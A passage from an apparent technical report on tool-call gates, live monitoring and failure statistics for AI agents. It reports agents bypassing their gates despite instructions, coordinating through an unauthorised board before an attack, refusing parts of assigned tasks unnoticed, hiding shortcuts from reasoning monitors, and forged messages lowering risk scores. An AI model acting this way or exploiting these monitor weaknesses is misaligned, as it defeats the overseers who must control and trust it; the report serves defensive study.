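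For C-Trace, Kahani and colleagues set up the GPT-4o mini agents never to refuse a request, so that the model's own refusals would not make the gate look more effective. The results therefore depend mainly on the labels. When half the data labels were missing, up to 60% of the attacks that would have caused a violation succeeded. Only the rule on declared purposes was unaffected, because it does not use those labels. Conversation history also mattered. Microsoft's Presidio, which recognises personal data in single messages but keeps no record of the conversation, let through 98% of the attempts to bypass consent in the shopping agent.

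### Duties that a refusal cannot perform

As Schneider's analysis predicts, none of these gates can make an agent carry out a duty by refusing its calls. Agent-C's language can express the duty to close a file after opening it, but if the model ends the session with the file still open, Agent-C can only mark the session as having ended in error. Its proof about complete sessions covers only those that end properly. C-Trace can stop an agent from mentioning a customer after an erasure request, but the company's database has to erase the customer's data.

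An AgentSpec rule can also run a predefined action, such as sending the reboot message. The gate itself then acts on the customer's account, so its engineers have to make sure the action is right every time the rule fires.

### When a gate's guarantee is exact

A gate is certain to prevent a harm only if every call that could cause the harm passes through the gate, the gate's information is still correct when the call takes effect, and the gate's rules cover the harm. In practice, each of these conditions can fail.

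An agent may find a way around the gate. Zabolotnii recounts an incident reported by the developers of an open-source agent framework. Their agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task environment and used it despite an explicit instruction not to. The agent saved the bypass as a reusable skill, and the framework's later rounds of self-improvement made the skill more effective. Checking only the official tools would not have covered calls made through the other interface.

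The gate's information can also be out of date. Agent-C's guarantee assumes that no other process changes the records between the check and the action. A telephone company cannot assume this, because its contracts expire at midnight and its employees edit accounts all day. The security organisation OWASP describes a related failure. An agent receives authorisation for a purchase, the user's spending limit then falls, and the purchase goes ahead on the old authorisation.

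A check can fail even with current information if that information describes the wrong thing. One simple gate in Zabolotnii's tests checked only the file path the agent declared and did not check where links led, so it allowed all 12 writes in which the path was a link to a location outside the permitted area.

Finally, the rules may fail to cover a harmful action. Zabolotnii revised the coding gate's detectors and reported that the gate then stopped all 87 forbidden changes written for the study. A model from another company, given the policy but not the gate's code or the earlier cases, then wrote 79 more. The gate admitted 35. Excluding faults in the test, dummy passwords that the gate ignores on purpose, and changes that its detectors were never meant to catch, it missed 16 of 62. These included passwords in forms that the detector did not recognise and several ways of switching off a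 program's tests. The scoring gate with tuned settings missed the same cases, because combining detectors differently cannot make up for a missing one.

### The reference monitor, least privilege and zero trust

In a 1972 study for the US Air Force, James Anderson set similar conditions for operating systems. He described a reference monitor, a component that checks a program's attempts to use files or devices. It must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. An agent's gate needs all three properties. Resistance to tampering is important because some agents rewrite their own instructions, skills and supporting code, and they must not be able to change the gate's rules.

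An operating system checks whether a particular user may open a particular file, and both have exact names. C-Trace instead has to infer from free text whether a message contains someone's health data, and it can be wrong. Anderson's requirements do not prevent such errors, because a monitor can be small, tamper-proof and always in use, and still apply its rules to a mislabelled message.

Least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out in 1975, is the principle that each program should have only the permissions its job requires. It applies to agents almost unchanged. If the telephone agent has no tool for running scripts against the database, nobody has to write a rule against running them. Deciding what a job requires is hard, though, when the agent chooses its own steps. Zabolotnii cites a study in which leading models, when asked to work out an agent's permissions,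 omitted some that the task needed and granted others that it did not use. A permitted call can also be wrong at that moment, as when an agent drafts a prescription from an old list of the patient's medicines.

Zero trust is a more recent response to networks that treated anything inside the company's perimeter as safe. Under zero trust, a system decides on each request using current information, such as the requester's identity and the condition of the device, and doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside the network. A gate that checks every call applies the same idea to agents. But zero trust mostly establishes who is making the request, and an agent with valid credentials on a healthy device may be acting on malicious text that filters missed in an email. The gate therefore also has to examine the requested action.

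### Knowing which agent is asking

A gate still has to identify which agent is making a request and on whose behalf. If several agents share one employee's login, the gate cannot apply different limits to them, and the log cannot show which one restored a line. Revoking the login after one agent's mistake would also lock out the other agents and the employee.

Standards for this are at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the draft raises the question of how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that can use their systems with little supervision. It proposes a project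 to adapt existing identity systems to agents rather than a finished standard. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the draft received more than 600 formal responses. In October, NIST published a post on principles for managing agents' identities, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

An agent can keep its name and credentials while its model, instructions and memory all change. A gate that identifies the agent by name may therefore be relying on tests that were run on a different system, a problem that seldom arises with employees.

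### Deciding permission again as evidence changes

In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (November 2026) proposes making an agent's permissions depend on the evidence that currently supports them. Shajari observes that an action can wait between approval and execution. In the main example, a trading agent's order is approved under version 41 of the agent's permissions and joins a queue. While the order waits, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit, and the version number changes to 42. Software that treats everything in the queue as approved would now submit a trade that the agent is no longer allowed to make. If the software compares the version numbers first, it rejects the order, and the agent has to apply again under the new limit.

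The limit in this example fell without anyone editing a policy because the system derives permissions in steps. It collects evidence about the agent, such as test results, and keeps only what is valid and applicable. It then works out which claims about the agent that evidence supports, for example that the agent trades reliably without supervision. A policy turns the supported claims into permissions, which cannot exceed a ceiling set by the agent's owner. The version number changes only if the permissions do.

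The most useful part of the proposal is its distinction between valid and applicable evidence. A test of the trading agent in calm markets remains valid after a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. Similarly, when an agent updates its own memory and skills, tests of the earlier version remain valid but may not apply to the new one. Officials renew a system's authorisation for similar reasons, though usually much less often.

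Systems that reconsider permission while a resource is in use already existed, and Shajari presents the link from evidence to permission as new. In a prototype with a simulated broker, the owner capped each order at $30,000, and the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the simulated market entered conditions that the tests had not covered, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose practice trades for a person to approve. The agent regained its earlier permissions when the market returned to its previous state. Given the same evidence, a more tolerant policy let the agent keep trading live, with a limit of $5,000. Changing the colour theme of a dashboard, included as a control, had no effect.

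The prototype also rejected an order with an out-of-date approval before it reached the broker. But the test supplied the old approval directly to the gate, and no order waited in a queue. The test did not compare the method with a gate that reads the current limit before submitting each order, which would also have stopped the oversized trade. A version number, though, catches any change in permissions, including those that no single limit expresses. All the tests involved trading, and the proposal's provisions for learning agents and for evidence from live behaviour remain untested.

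Even when permissions are checked just before execution, they can change before the broker accepts the order. A company can prevent this within its own database by comparing the version number and changing the record in a single indivisible step. An outside broker's system would have to make the comparison itself, which the prototype's simulated broker did not do.

Zabolotnii's runtime assurance contract addresses the same problem for approvals. An approval applies to particular versions of the request, the rules and the information behind them, and it lapses if any of these changes before the action. In 18 short scenarios written to test this, the full version of the software handled every one correctly, while a version that kept old approvals in force handled 13. On 72 further decisions about merging code, the full version agreed every time with two AI judges that had not seen its answers.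 So did a separately written conventional program that tracked the same information. The benefit therefore seems to come from tracking versions, which a company could do without adopting the rest of the scheme.

### The limits of human approval

Escalation works only if somebody is available to decide. Suppose the telephone company's agents propose 5,000 account changes a day and an employee needs one minute to review each. The reviews would take more than 80 hours a day, which is the work of about ten full-time employees. According to TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026), companies are expected to run agents by the thousands soon, and human approval, though common, is not always the recommended safeguard.

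There is little evidence on how well people decide at that volume. In the AgentSpec coding test, Wang and colleagues acted as the user and carefully examined each flagged program. They let 58 of the 333 through as harmless, including all 24 in one category. An employee who sees that many false alarms may start approving requests without reading them. The test does not show how often that would happen, because the reviewers were the researchers, who had a strong reason to pay attention.

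One remedy is to send people only the calls that look risky, but something has to select those calls. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a model scored each proposed call for risk out of ten and held any that scored 3 or more for a person to review. When its developers attacked it with a forged user message, the average score of a harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the score fell below 3, so no person would have seen the call. A fixed rule, such as requiring review of every payment above a certain amount, is cruder, but a persuasive message does not change it.

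The company must also decide what happens when no reviewer is free. Under the runtime assurance contract, a call that needs review must wait or stop, and the gate may never approve it just because time has run out. This prevents automatic approvals when the queue is overloaded, but a customer entitled to service may spend the night without a phone, and in a hospital the same rule could delay treatment.

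### Proving the gate's own code

A gate is software, and a bug in it could let through calls it should block. The usual defence is testing. Kahani and colleagues wrote C-Trace's rules in three programming languages and compared the results. The working version agreed with one of the others on all 400 traces tested and with the other on all 720 traces tested. This is good evidence that the three versions express the same rules, but it doesn't show whether they agree on other traces.

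A proof can cover every input. Agent-C's proof does this for the gate's algorithm, but not for the program that implements it or the solver it relies on. Proofs about actual code have been rare because they take so much expert work. Verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years.

That cost is now falling. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic describes a project with its partner Theorem in which the company's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs it had found before it could complete a proof. A gate is small compared with most software, so companies that could never have paid for a proof of its code should now be able to afford one.

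The proof covers only the property being proved. For example, the project proved that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. This result doesn't cover larger inputs or multiple threads, and a gate with no memory errors could still give the wrong answer by reading the date a contract started instead of the date it ended.

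Even a proof that the gate enforces the contract rule itself would assume that the record is correct and that no other tool can restore a line.

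## Monitoring live behaviour

A gate decides on one proposed call at a time, so it misses failures that involve no forbidden call. The telephone company's agent might promise a customer that an expired line will work again by evening. It might also look up several hundred customers who never contacted the company, with each lookup allowed by its permissions. A monitor can catch such failures by scoring the events that the company's software logs and passing suspicious ones to a reviewer, who decides what to do. A violation can go unnoticed during logging, scoring or review.

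### What the log has to contain

*Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) lists what a company should be able to establish about an agent's action afterwards. Besides the gate's verdict and the reason for it, the log should identify the agent and its owner, the agent's permissions at the time, and the material it had read beforehand. That material matters more for agents than for ordinary programs because a document or a message from another agent can change what an agent does next. For example, a reviewer judging a restoration needs the line's record as the agent saw it, because an employee may have edited the record since.

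The evidence about one run is usually spread across several systems. The model's output may be with its supplier, the list of changes in the billing system, and the conversation in the messaging service. The company can combine these records only if every entry has the same run identifier and the systems' clocks agree. The agent must read a line's record before restoring the line, but if the billing system's clock runs two seconds slow, a run that followed this rule could appear to break it.

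Some failures become visible only when a monitor compares runs. Goli cites an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research into an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A monitor that scored each run separately might have detected one agent posting a message, but not the hundreds of others using the same board.

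### Protecting the log

An agent that can write to its own log can also remove evidence from it, either deliberately or while tidying up files. The logging software should therefore use credentials the agent does not hold, and the storage should allow new entries but not edits.

A hash chain makes later edits detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing a single character changes the fingerprint. The software computes the fingerprint of each entry from the entry's text and the previous fingerprint:

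*h*ᵢ = *H*(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

If somebody changes the log entry for a restore call, the entry's text no longer matches its stored fingerprint. But an intruder who controls the whole log can recompute every fingerprint from that point on, so the company should regularly copy the latest one to a system the intruder cannot reach.

The chain cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a failure, though in chats with contractors rather than agent runs. A setting meant only for internal use switched off both the filters' blocking and the logging of what they flagged. Anthropic still had the raw transcripts, so it later used its model Claude Sonnet 5 to review every message that people had sent. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

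An operator can reduce this risk by storing raw traces separately from the monitor's alarms. The operator can also send a harmless test violation through the system every hour and investigate whenever no alarm goes off.

### Rules, anomaly detectors and judges

The simplest monitor applies fixed rules to the live trace. These rules take little compute, and a reviewer can see which one fired and why. In Huang's comparison, the rule checker flagged more runs than any other check. But a rule that checks restore calls will not catch the agent promising that service will return.

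An anomaly detector instead learns what normal activity looks like and flags departures from it. If the telephone agent usually reads three customer records in a conversation and suddenly reads 300, the detector can raise an alarm even though nobody wrote a rule about it. But a common violation looks normal to the detector, as forbidden restorations would if it were trained on Huang's runs. It also raises false alarms when activity changes for legitimate reasons, such as a sales campaign that brings in different requests.

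Unusual network traffic can help reveal that an agent is misbehaving. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent attempted to insert malicious code into an open-source project. According to Goli, the institute's monitoring detected data leaving the test system through Tor, a network that can hide where traffic comes from, and staff contained the incident within an hour. A fixed rule against Tor would have caught the same traffic, so the incident does not show whether anomaly detection or fixed rules work better. One incident also cannot establish how often the monitoring raises false alarms.

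A third option is to have a language model read the trace and judge it against a written description of what the agent may do. Such a judge can recognise the false promise in the telephone conversation, however the agent words it. But text in the trace can influence a judge, as a forged user message did in the research system that Zabolotnii cites. A judge can also misread a trace. The judge that Tan and colleagues used disagreed with people about one time in nine on a simpler task, which would be far too often for a monitor of 100,000 actions a day.

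### AgentGuard's estimate of where a run is heading

These monitors mostly react to what has already appeared in the trace. Koohestani (2025) proposes *AgentGuard*, which estimates what an agent is likely to do next. A developer first divides the agent's possible situations into states and its tool calls into actions. While the agent works, AgentGuard records each step as a state, an action and the state that followed.

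AgentGuard uses these counts to build a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) of reaching state *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*. The model assumes that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance of reaching a given state, and AgentGuard can alert a person or start a predefined response when the result crosses a threshold. It repeats the calculation in the background as new steps arrive.

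Suppose past traces show that after reading an expired record, the telephone agent asks for payment 40% of the time and otherwise transfers the customer. Customers pay after 80% of these requests, and the agent then restores the line half the time. The chance of a forbidden restoration is 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.16 when the expired record arrives, and it rises to 0.5 once the customer has paid. With a threshold of 0.3, the monitor would raise the alarm after the payment and before the restoration.

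This calculation uses the frequencies of the agent's own choices. AgentGuard's probability queries instead return a maximum, which in a Markov decision process is the probability of an outcome under the choices that make it most likely. An agent that always asked for payment and always restored the line would reach the forbidden state with probability 0.8, so the maximum is 0.8 even if the real agent rarely does this. The maximum is a useful worst case when the danger comes from the environment, such as a tool that sometimes fails, but an operator also needs the frequencies when the danger comes from the agent's choices.

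The result also depends on how the developer defines the states. If the states leave out the contract date, expired and running lines both count as "customer has paid", a state in which restoring the line is usually right. Old data can also hide a change in behaviour. Suppose the agent restored expired lines in 100 of 10,000 earlier cases and then in 250 of the next 500. Weighting every case equally would give an estimated chance of restoration of about 3%, although the recent rate is 50%. Koohestani suggests learning methods designed for changing environments, which would give more weight to recent cases.

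Koohestani illustrates AgentGuard with RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs using 14 tools. The learned model might show, for example, that after forming a hypothesis the agent searches the code 75% of the time and looks for similar function calls the other 25%. AgentGuard can then estimate the chance that the repair succeeds and the number of cycles the agent will need. A very high cycle count suggests the agent is stuck in a loop. The demonstration shows the parts work together, but it did not measure how many failures AgentGuard catches or how many false alarms it raises. Koohestani also notes that rechecking the whole model could become slow for complex agents.

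### Why nearly all alarms can be false

Even a monitor with good error rates can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are violations. The monitor has a recall of 95%, so it flags 95% of the violations, and its false-alarm rate is 1%, so it also flags 1% of the acceptable actions. On an average day, it raises

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 true alarms and 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false ones.

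Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are violations, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Raising recall to 100% would add only one true alarm every two days. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500 acceptable actions for half the alarms to be real.

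Reviewing in stages is usually more practical. A cheap monitor examines everything, a slower one re-examines its alarms, and people see what remains. Assume that the second monitor keeps 90% of the real violations it receives and that each case takes a person ten minutes. The workload then depends on how many of the first monitor's false alarms the second one repeats:

| Arrangement | Cases for people per day | Real violations among them | Share that are real | Review time |
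|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor only | 1,009 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 168 hours |
| Second monitor repeats 2% of the false alarms | 29 | 8.6 | 30% | 5 hours |
| Second monitor repeats 20% of the false alarms | 209 | 8.6 | 4% | 35 hours |

In the better case, the second monitor cuts the reviewing work from 21 full-time jobs to less than one, but the system misses about one more violation a day. An operator can easily produce the worse case by accident, by using similar models for both monitors and giving them the same text, since they are then likely to misclassify the same actions. The operator should therefore measure the second monitor's false-alarm rate on the first monitor's alarms, because its rate on ordinary actions will be lower.

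Recall is harder to measure, since nobody has a list of the violations that the monitor missed. In this example, someone who checked 1,000 random unflagged actions every day would find a missed violation about once every 200 days. Planting known violations gives a quicker estimate, but it is accurate only if they are as hard to spot as the real ones.

### How Anthropic monitors its own agents

The largest published search is a review Anthropic carried out after its models had entered outside systems during security tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the company searched 481 million transcripts in two stages and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer examination. It then used its own models, along with tools that examine a model's internal workings, to establish what had happened. Even if each of the four cases had left a hundred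 relevant transcripts, they would make up fewer than one in 20,000 of those flagged.

That search covered past activity. For routine monitoring, Anthropic lists several layers, including automatic checks on recorded use of its coding tool, checks on proposed code changes, and security monitoring. In August 2026 it disclosed how much of its internal traffic its monitors covered. One monitor checked all extended-reasoning output from common agent software, but without the prompts. Another checked both prompts and output for 25% of consequential tool calls from common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic involving tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. A further stage filtered out false alarms and sent about 50 runs a week to researchers.

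Both the sampling and the missing prompts limit what these monitors can find. With ten violations a day, as in the earlier example, a monitor with 95% recall and a sampling rate of 0.2% would catch one about every 53 days. Sampling can show that a fault is common but is a poor way to find a rare one. The contract rule would also be hard to check from output alone, because a permitted restoration and a forbidden one can look identical without the line's record. Anthropic acknowledged that its monitoring did not cover all use of agents and that there were simple ways to disable it.

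### What happens after an alarm

Someone must be responsible for each alarm and have the authority to act on it. At the telephone company, the reviewer would open the joined trace, check the contract date and decide whether the agent broke the rule. If it did, the company would follow its plan for stopping the agent and repairing the damage. A sudden rise in alarms, even minor ones, may call for a statistical check on whether the agent's behaviour has changed.

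Reviewers will want to suppress a harmless pattern that triggers false alarms every day, but suppressing alarms too broadly can hide real violations. If the company silenced every alarm about restorations by employees' test accounts, an agent that used one of those accounts to make a restoration would go unnoticed. The company should therefore rerun its planted violations after each change to the monitor.

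Many organisations have not settled these questions. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor detected an anomaly.

### Keeping the monitor independent of the agent

An agent's own account of its work is weak evidence that it stayed within its limits. Huang's agent often claimed success without evidence. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Claude agents at Anthropic refused parts of an assigned task and that nobody noticed until a manual review three days later. A monitor that relied on the agents' reports could have missed both problems.

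The monitor should be independent of the agent at several levels. Like a gate, it should be out of the agent's reach, running as a separate process with its own credentials. It should also use evidence that the agent does not write. At the telephone company, it would check the billing system's record of a restoration rather than the agent's summary of the conversation. In the UK institute's incident, the alarm came from network traffic, which a reassuring message from the agent would not have changed.

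Two copies of one model are likely to share blind spots, so using a different model as the judge gives further protection. This protection can seem greater than it is, because even models from different companies may learn similar mistakes from similar training data, and a malicious email that misleads the agent may also mislead any judge that reads it. One precaution is to give the first judge only the tool calls and the returned records, and to show the full conversation to a second judge. A persuasive customer message cannot sway the first judge, but that judge also cannot detect a false promise to a customer.

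### Written reasoning as evidence

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text can reveal an intention that the action alone does not show. If the telephone agent writes that the contract has ended but the customer will leave a bad rating, a monitor can raise an alarm before the restore call. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, argues for using such reasoning as evidence. Manual checking was then the only general way to deal with agents that take shortcuts to earn reward in training, and the paper considered it unlikely to scale. It also reports that, with further training, agents found shortcuts that were more complex and harder to detect.

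A model's written reasoning is less valuable as evidence if training teaches the model to make it look innocent. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the written reasoning as well. Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2% to 36.4%.

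A monitor that counted suspicious words would therefore have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. A monitor that read the reasoning perfectly would have done better, but it could have caught at most 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start and 63.6% at the end, because the reasoning did not mention the rest. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in mentions, but the runs were small and give little indication of how large the effect would be in other models.

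For this reason, Google avoids penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) also reports that the finished model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so. Keeping reasoning out of the reward takes continuous checking. According to Webull, Anthropic estimates that reasoning leaked into reward calculations in at least 2.7% of training episodes for two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. New controls are meant to bring this below 0.1%.

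Even without such leaks, training can work against a monitor, as Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues. Consider an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches a violation. In a simplified version of the argument, a violation adds *g* to the reward, the monitor catches it with probability *r*, and the penalty is *P*. Training then favours the violation whenever

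*g* > *rP*

If a violation gains the agent 10 points and the penalty for being caught is 50, the agent benefits on average as long as the monitor catches fewer than one in five violations. Raising the penalty or improving the monitor reduces this benefit, but the agent still gains if it learns a form of violation that the monitor rarely catches. More training can therefore make the agent harder to monitor. Baum argues that a similar incentive favours reasoning in which the agent convinces itself to commit a violation, even if the reward doesn't directly depend on the reasoning. The argument concerns incentives and does not show how strong the effect is in practice.

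Honest reasoning can also mislead a monitor. The Next Web reports that in one incident examined in Anthropic's search, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence in its environment that it was not. A monitor that accepted this belief would have treated a real attack as part of an exercise.

Suspicious reasoning is a good reason to raise an alarm, but innocent reasoning should not cancel an alarm raised by the agent's actions. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when reasoning is the main clue. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write. In October 2026, Cheng observed that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a benchmark of this ability, and that the benchmark did not exist when Gemini 3.1 Pro was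 released.

### What security monitoring offers, and what is still missing

Computer security teams have long dealt with logs, rare events and too many alarms. NIST's Special Publication 800-137 (2011) describes continuous monitoring for federal agencies as a cycle. An agency decides what to measure and how often, collects the data, analyses and reports the findings, responds to them, and revises the plan. "Continuous" here means often enough to support decisions about risk, so an agency can check some controls every minute and others every few months.

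Large organisations usually send logs from all their systems to one central program, which puts them into a common format and looks for related events. Analysts in a security operations centre, often staffed around the clock, sort the resulting alarms and pass the serious ones to specialists. An agent's operator can adopt most of this, including the central log and the levels of review.

The methods for recognising a violation carry over less well. A known malicious file has the same fingerprint on every computer, so one company's discovery can protect many others. A forbidden restoration uses the same call as a permitted one, and reviewers can distinguish them only by checking the policy and the customer's record. Whoever reviews an agent's alarms therefore needs to understand both the business and its computer systems.

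Rao and colleagues, working at NIST, examined how far monitoring has developed for AI systems. They held three workshops in April and May 2025, with participants from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, and reviewed 87 papers. They divided monitoring into six categories:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended
- operations, or whether its infrastructure provides steady service
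- human factors, including the quality and transparency of its interactions with people
- security against attack and misuse
- compliance with laws and other rules
- large-scale impacts on people and society

Three of the gaps they describe affect every monitor discussed here. The first concerns drift. An operator needs the right answers to see that an agent has become less accurate, and in live use these are often late, expensive or unavailable. The telephone company, for example, may learn of a wrong refusal only if the customer complains. Participants also asked how to set the baseline for measuring change and how large a deviation should trigger a review.

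The second gap is that logs are scattered when an agent's components run on many machines. Communication delays make it impossible to capture the state of every component at the same instant. A shared run identifier helps an investigator reconstruct events later, but the live monitor may still have incomplete information.

The third is deception. A system that behaves well when it detects a monitor can make the monitor's record misleading, and participants asked how to tell whether a model was trying to undermine its monitoring. The concern has some basis, since Anthropic has reported rare cases of active obfuscation by earlier versions of one of its models. Planted violations do not help much because they test whether the monitor recognises known behaviour, not whether the agent is hiding something else.

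These findings come from participants' statements and published papers, so they show what practitioners find difficult but don't measure how often monitors fail. The workshops also took place more than a year before the agent incidents of mid-2026.

### Cost and privacy

Using a judge to read every trace means paying to run a second model for every task. Participants in the NIST workshops said that some organisations might avoid monitoring because of its cost, and that long agent tasks were especially costly to check. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents' behaviour open to inspection. Staged review reduces the cost of monitoring by using the judge on only a small share of events, but people who can interpret the alarms remain hard to hire.

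The operator can monitor more closely where an error would do more harm. Goli suggests that an agent that summarises public documents needs less detailed logging than one that moves money or changes records. At the telephone company, a rule that needs little computation could check every restoration, while a judge read a sample of the conversations in which the agent only answered questions. The sample would miss some false promises, but these are less serious than forbidden changes and easier to correct.

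Privacy also limits monitoring, because the details that make a log useful can expose customers. A complete trace of a telephone conversation may contain a name, an address and a payment history. Removing the names does not always prevent identification. Rao and colleagues report that the times and details of an agent's activities can let an outsider identify the user. Privacy law and contracts can also prevent a company from sharing its logs with the model's supplier, even when the supplier could best explain a fault.

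A company can restrict who reads the traces, hide details that a given check does not need, and delete traces after a set time. Each measure makes monitoring harder. Checking the contract rule requires the contract date but not the customer's name, and a short retention period may end before anyone discovers a fault. Services Australia, for example, learned on 10 September 2026 that an OpenAI agent had accessed non-public files on 18 June. A company that kept its traces for only 60 days would have deleted the evidence by then.

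A customer's request for erasure also conflicts with a log that nobody may alter. One solution is to keep the customer's data in a separate store and put only a hash computed from the data and a random value in the log's hash chain. The company can then delete the data and the random value without breaking the chain, but nobody can recheck the monitor's verdict on that customer's run afterwards.

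## What failure counts show, and for how long

A month without a violation is evidence that an agent keeps within its bounds, and statistics can show how strong that evidence is. Suppose the telephone company checks 3,000 runs and finds no violation in any of them. If the agent breaks a bound in a share *p* of its runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰

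When *p* is 1 in 1,000, this chance is just under 5%, and it is smaller for any higher *p*. The company can therefore exclude failure rates above 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. For *n* clean runs, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computer networks, uses this "rule of three" to plan its tests. It needs a few hundred clean runs in each test condition to support a claim that an agent does damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

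A short clean record is weak evidence of a low failure rate. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) describes a gate that stops asking for human approval once an agent has a clean record. Its threshold was ten clean approvals, which shows with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 25.9%. At the same confidence, showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 clean runs, below 2% takes 149, and below 0.5% takes 598. Each failure raises the number of runs needed. By the calculation in *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing robot control policies, showing with 90% confidence that the failure rate is below 5% takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two, and 132 with three.

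The upper limit differs from the chance that the next run will fail, which is about 8% after ten clean runs if every failure rate seemed equally likely beforehand. A low limit per run can also allow many failures in total. At a failure rate of 0.5% per action, an agent that takes 1,000 actions will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. If the telephone company's agents handle 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 1,000 means ten violations a day.

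AI developers sometimes report zero successes from very few trials. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, looked for one published safety result from each of eight developers. In three of them, the model never succeeded at a dangerous task: OpenAI reported 0 successes in 10 attempts at one task, Anthropic 0 in 4 reverse-engineering tasks, and Google 0 in 13 hacking challenges. If each attempt, task or challenge were an independent trial, the upper limits on the success rate would be 26%, 53% and 21%. But Anthropic and Google counted tasks that the model attempted repeatedly, so the formula does not apply directly to their results. Four other developers' claims gave no number of trials. One claim per developer is not enough to show how often developers run so few trials or omit the number.

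### When runs are alike, or stop being alike

The formula treats every run as an independent trial. Suppose the 3,000 runs were 300 customer scenarios repeated ten times each, and the agent always behaved the same way in a given scenario. The company would then have only 300 independent results, and the upper limit would be 1% instead of 0.1%.

Real agents fall between these extremes. In the telecom tests by Kang and colleagues, failures were concentrated in some tasks. After an attempt failed, *LEAF* (2026), which tests robots controlled by AI agents, ran the same task twice more, each time with a fresh agent. The two new results matched in 90.0% of 60 pairs with Claude Opus 5.5 and in 72.2% of 72 pairs with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Some of these matches would have occurred by chance, so the figures do not measure dependence exactly, but they suggest that the company usually learns more from a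 new scenario than from another run of an old one.

Dependence matters even more when an agent can keep trying. Developers test agents on some dangerous tasks, such as acquiring computing resources, by starting the agent at each step and recording whether it reaches the next. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate how much repeated attempts raise the risk when every test has failed. If *p* is the chance of passing each of four steps and *B* is the number of attempts at single steps, the chance of finishing the task is roughly *Bp*⁴ when every failure sends the agent back to the start. When the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is roughly (*Bp*)⁴/24, which grows much faster with *B*. If the agent fails all ten tests at each step, developers can be 97.5% confident that it has at most a 1% chance of finishing within 169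 attempts when failures send it back to the start. If it keeps completed steps, the same 40 failures support that 1% limit for only 10 attempts.

The calculation assumes that the chance of passing a step never rises above the tested rate, whatever happened earlier. A hidden shared cause can break this assumption. Suppose each of two steps always succeeds if a server is misconfigured, which is true of 10% of deployments, and fails otherwise. Each step then passes 10% of the time when tested in a fresh deployment. If the steps were independent, the chance of passing both would be 1%, but it is actually 10% because both depend on the same misconfiguration. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues state the assumption, but the tests do not check it.

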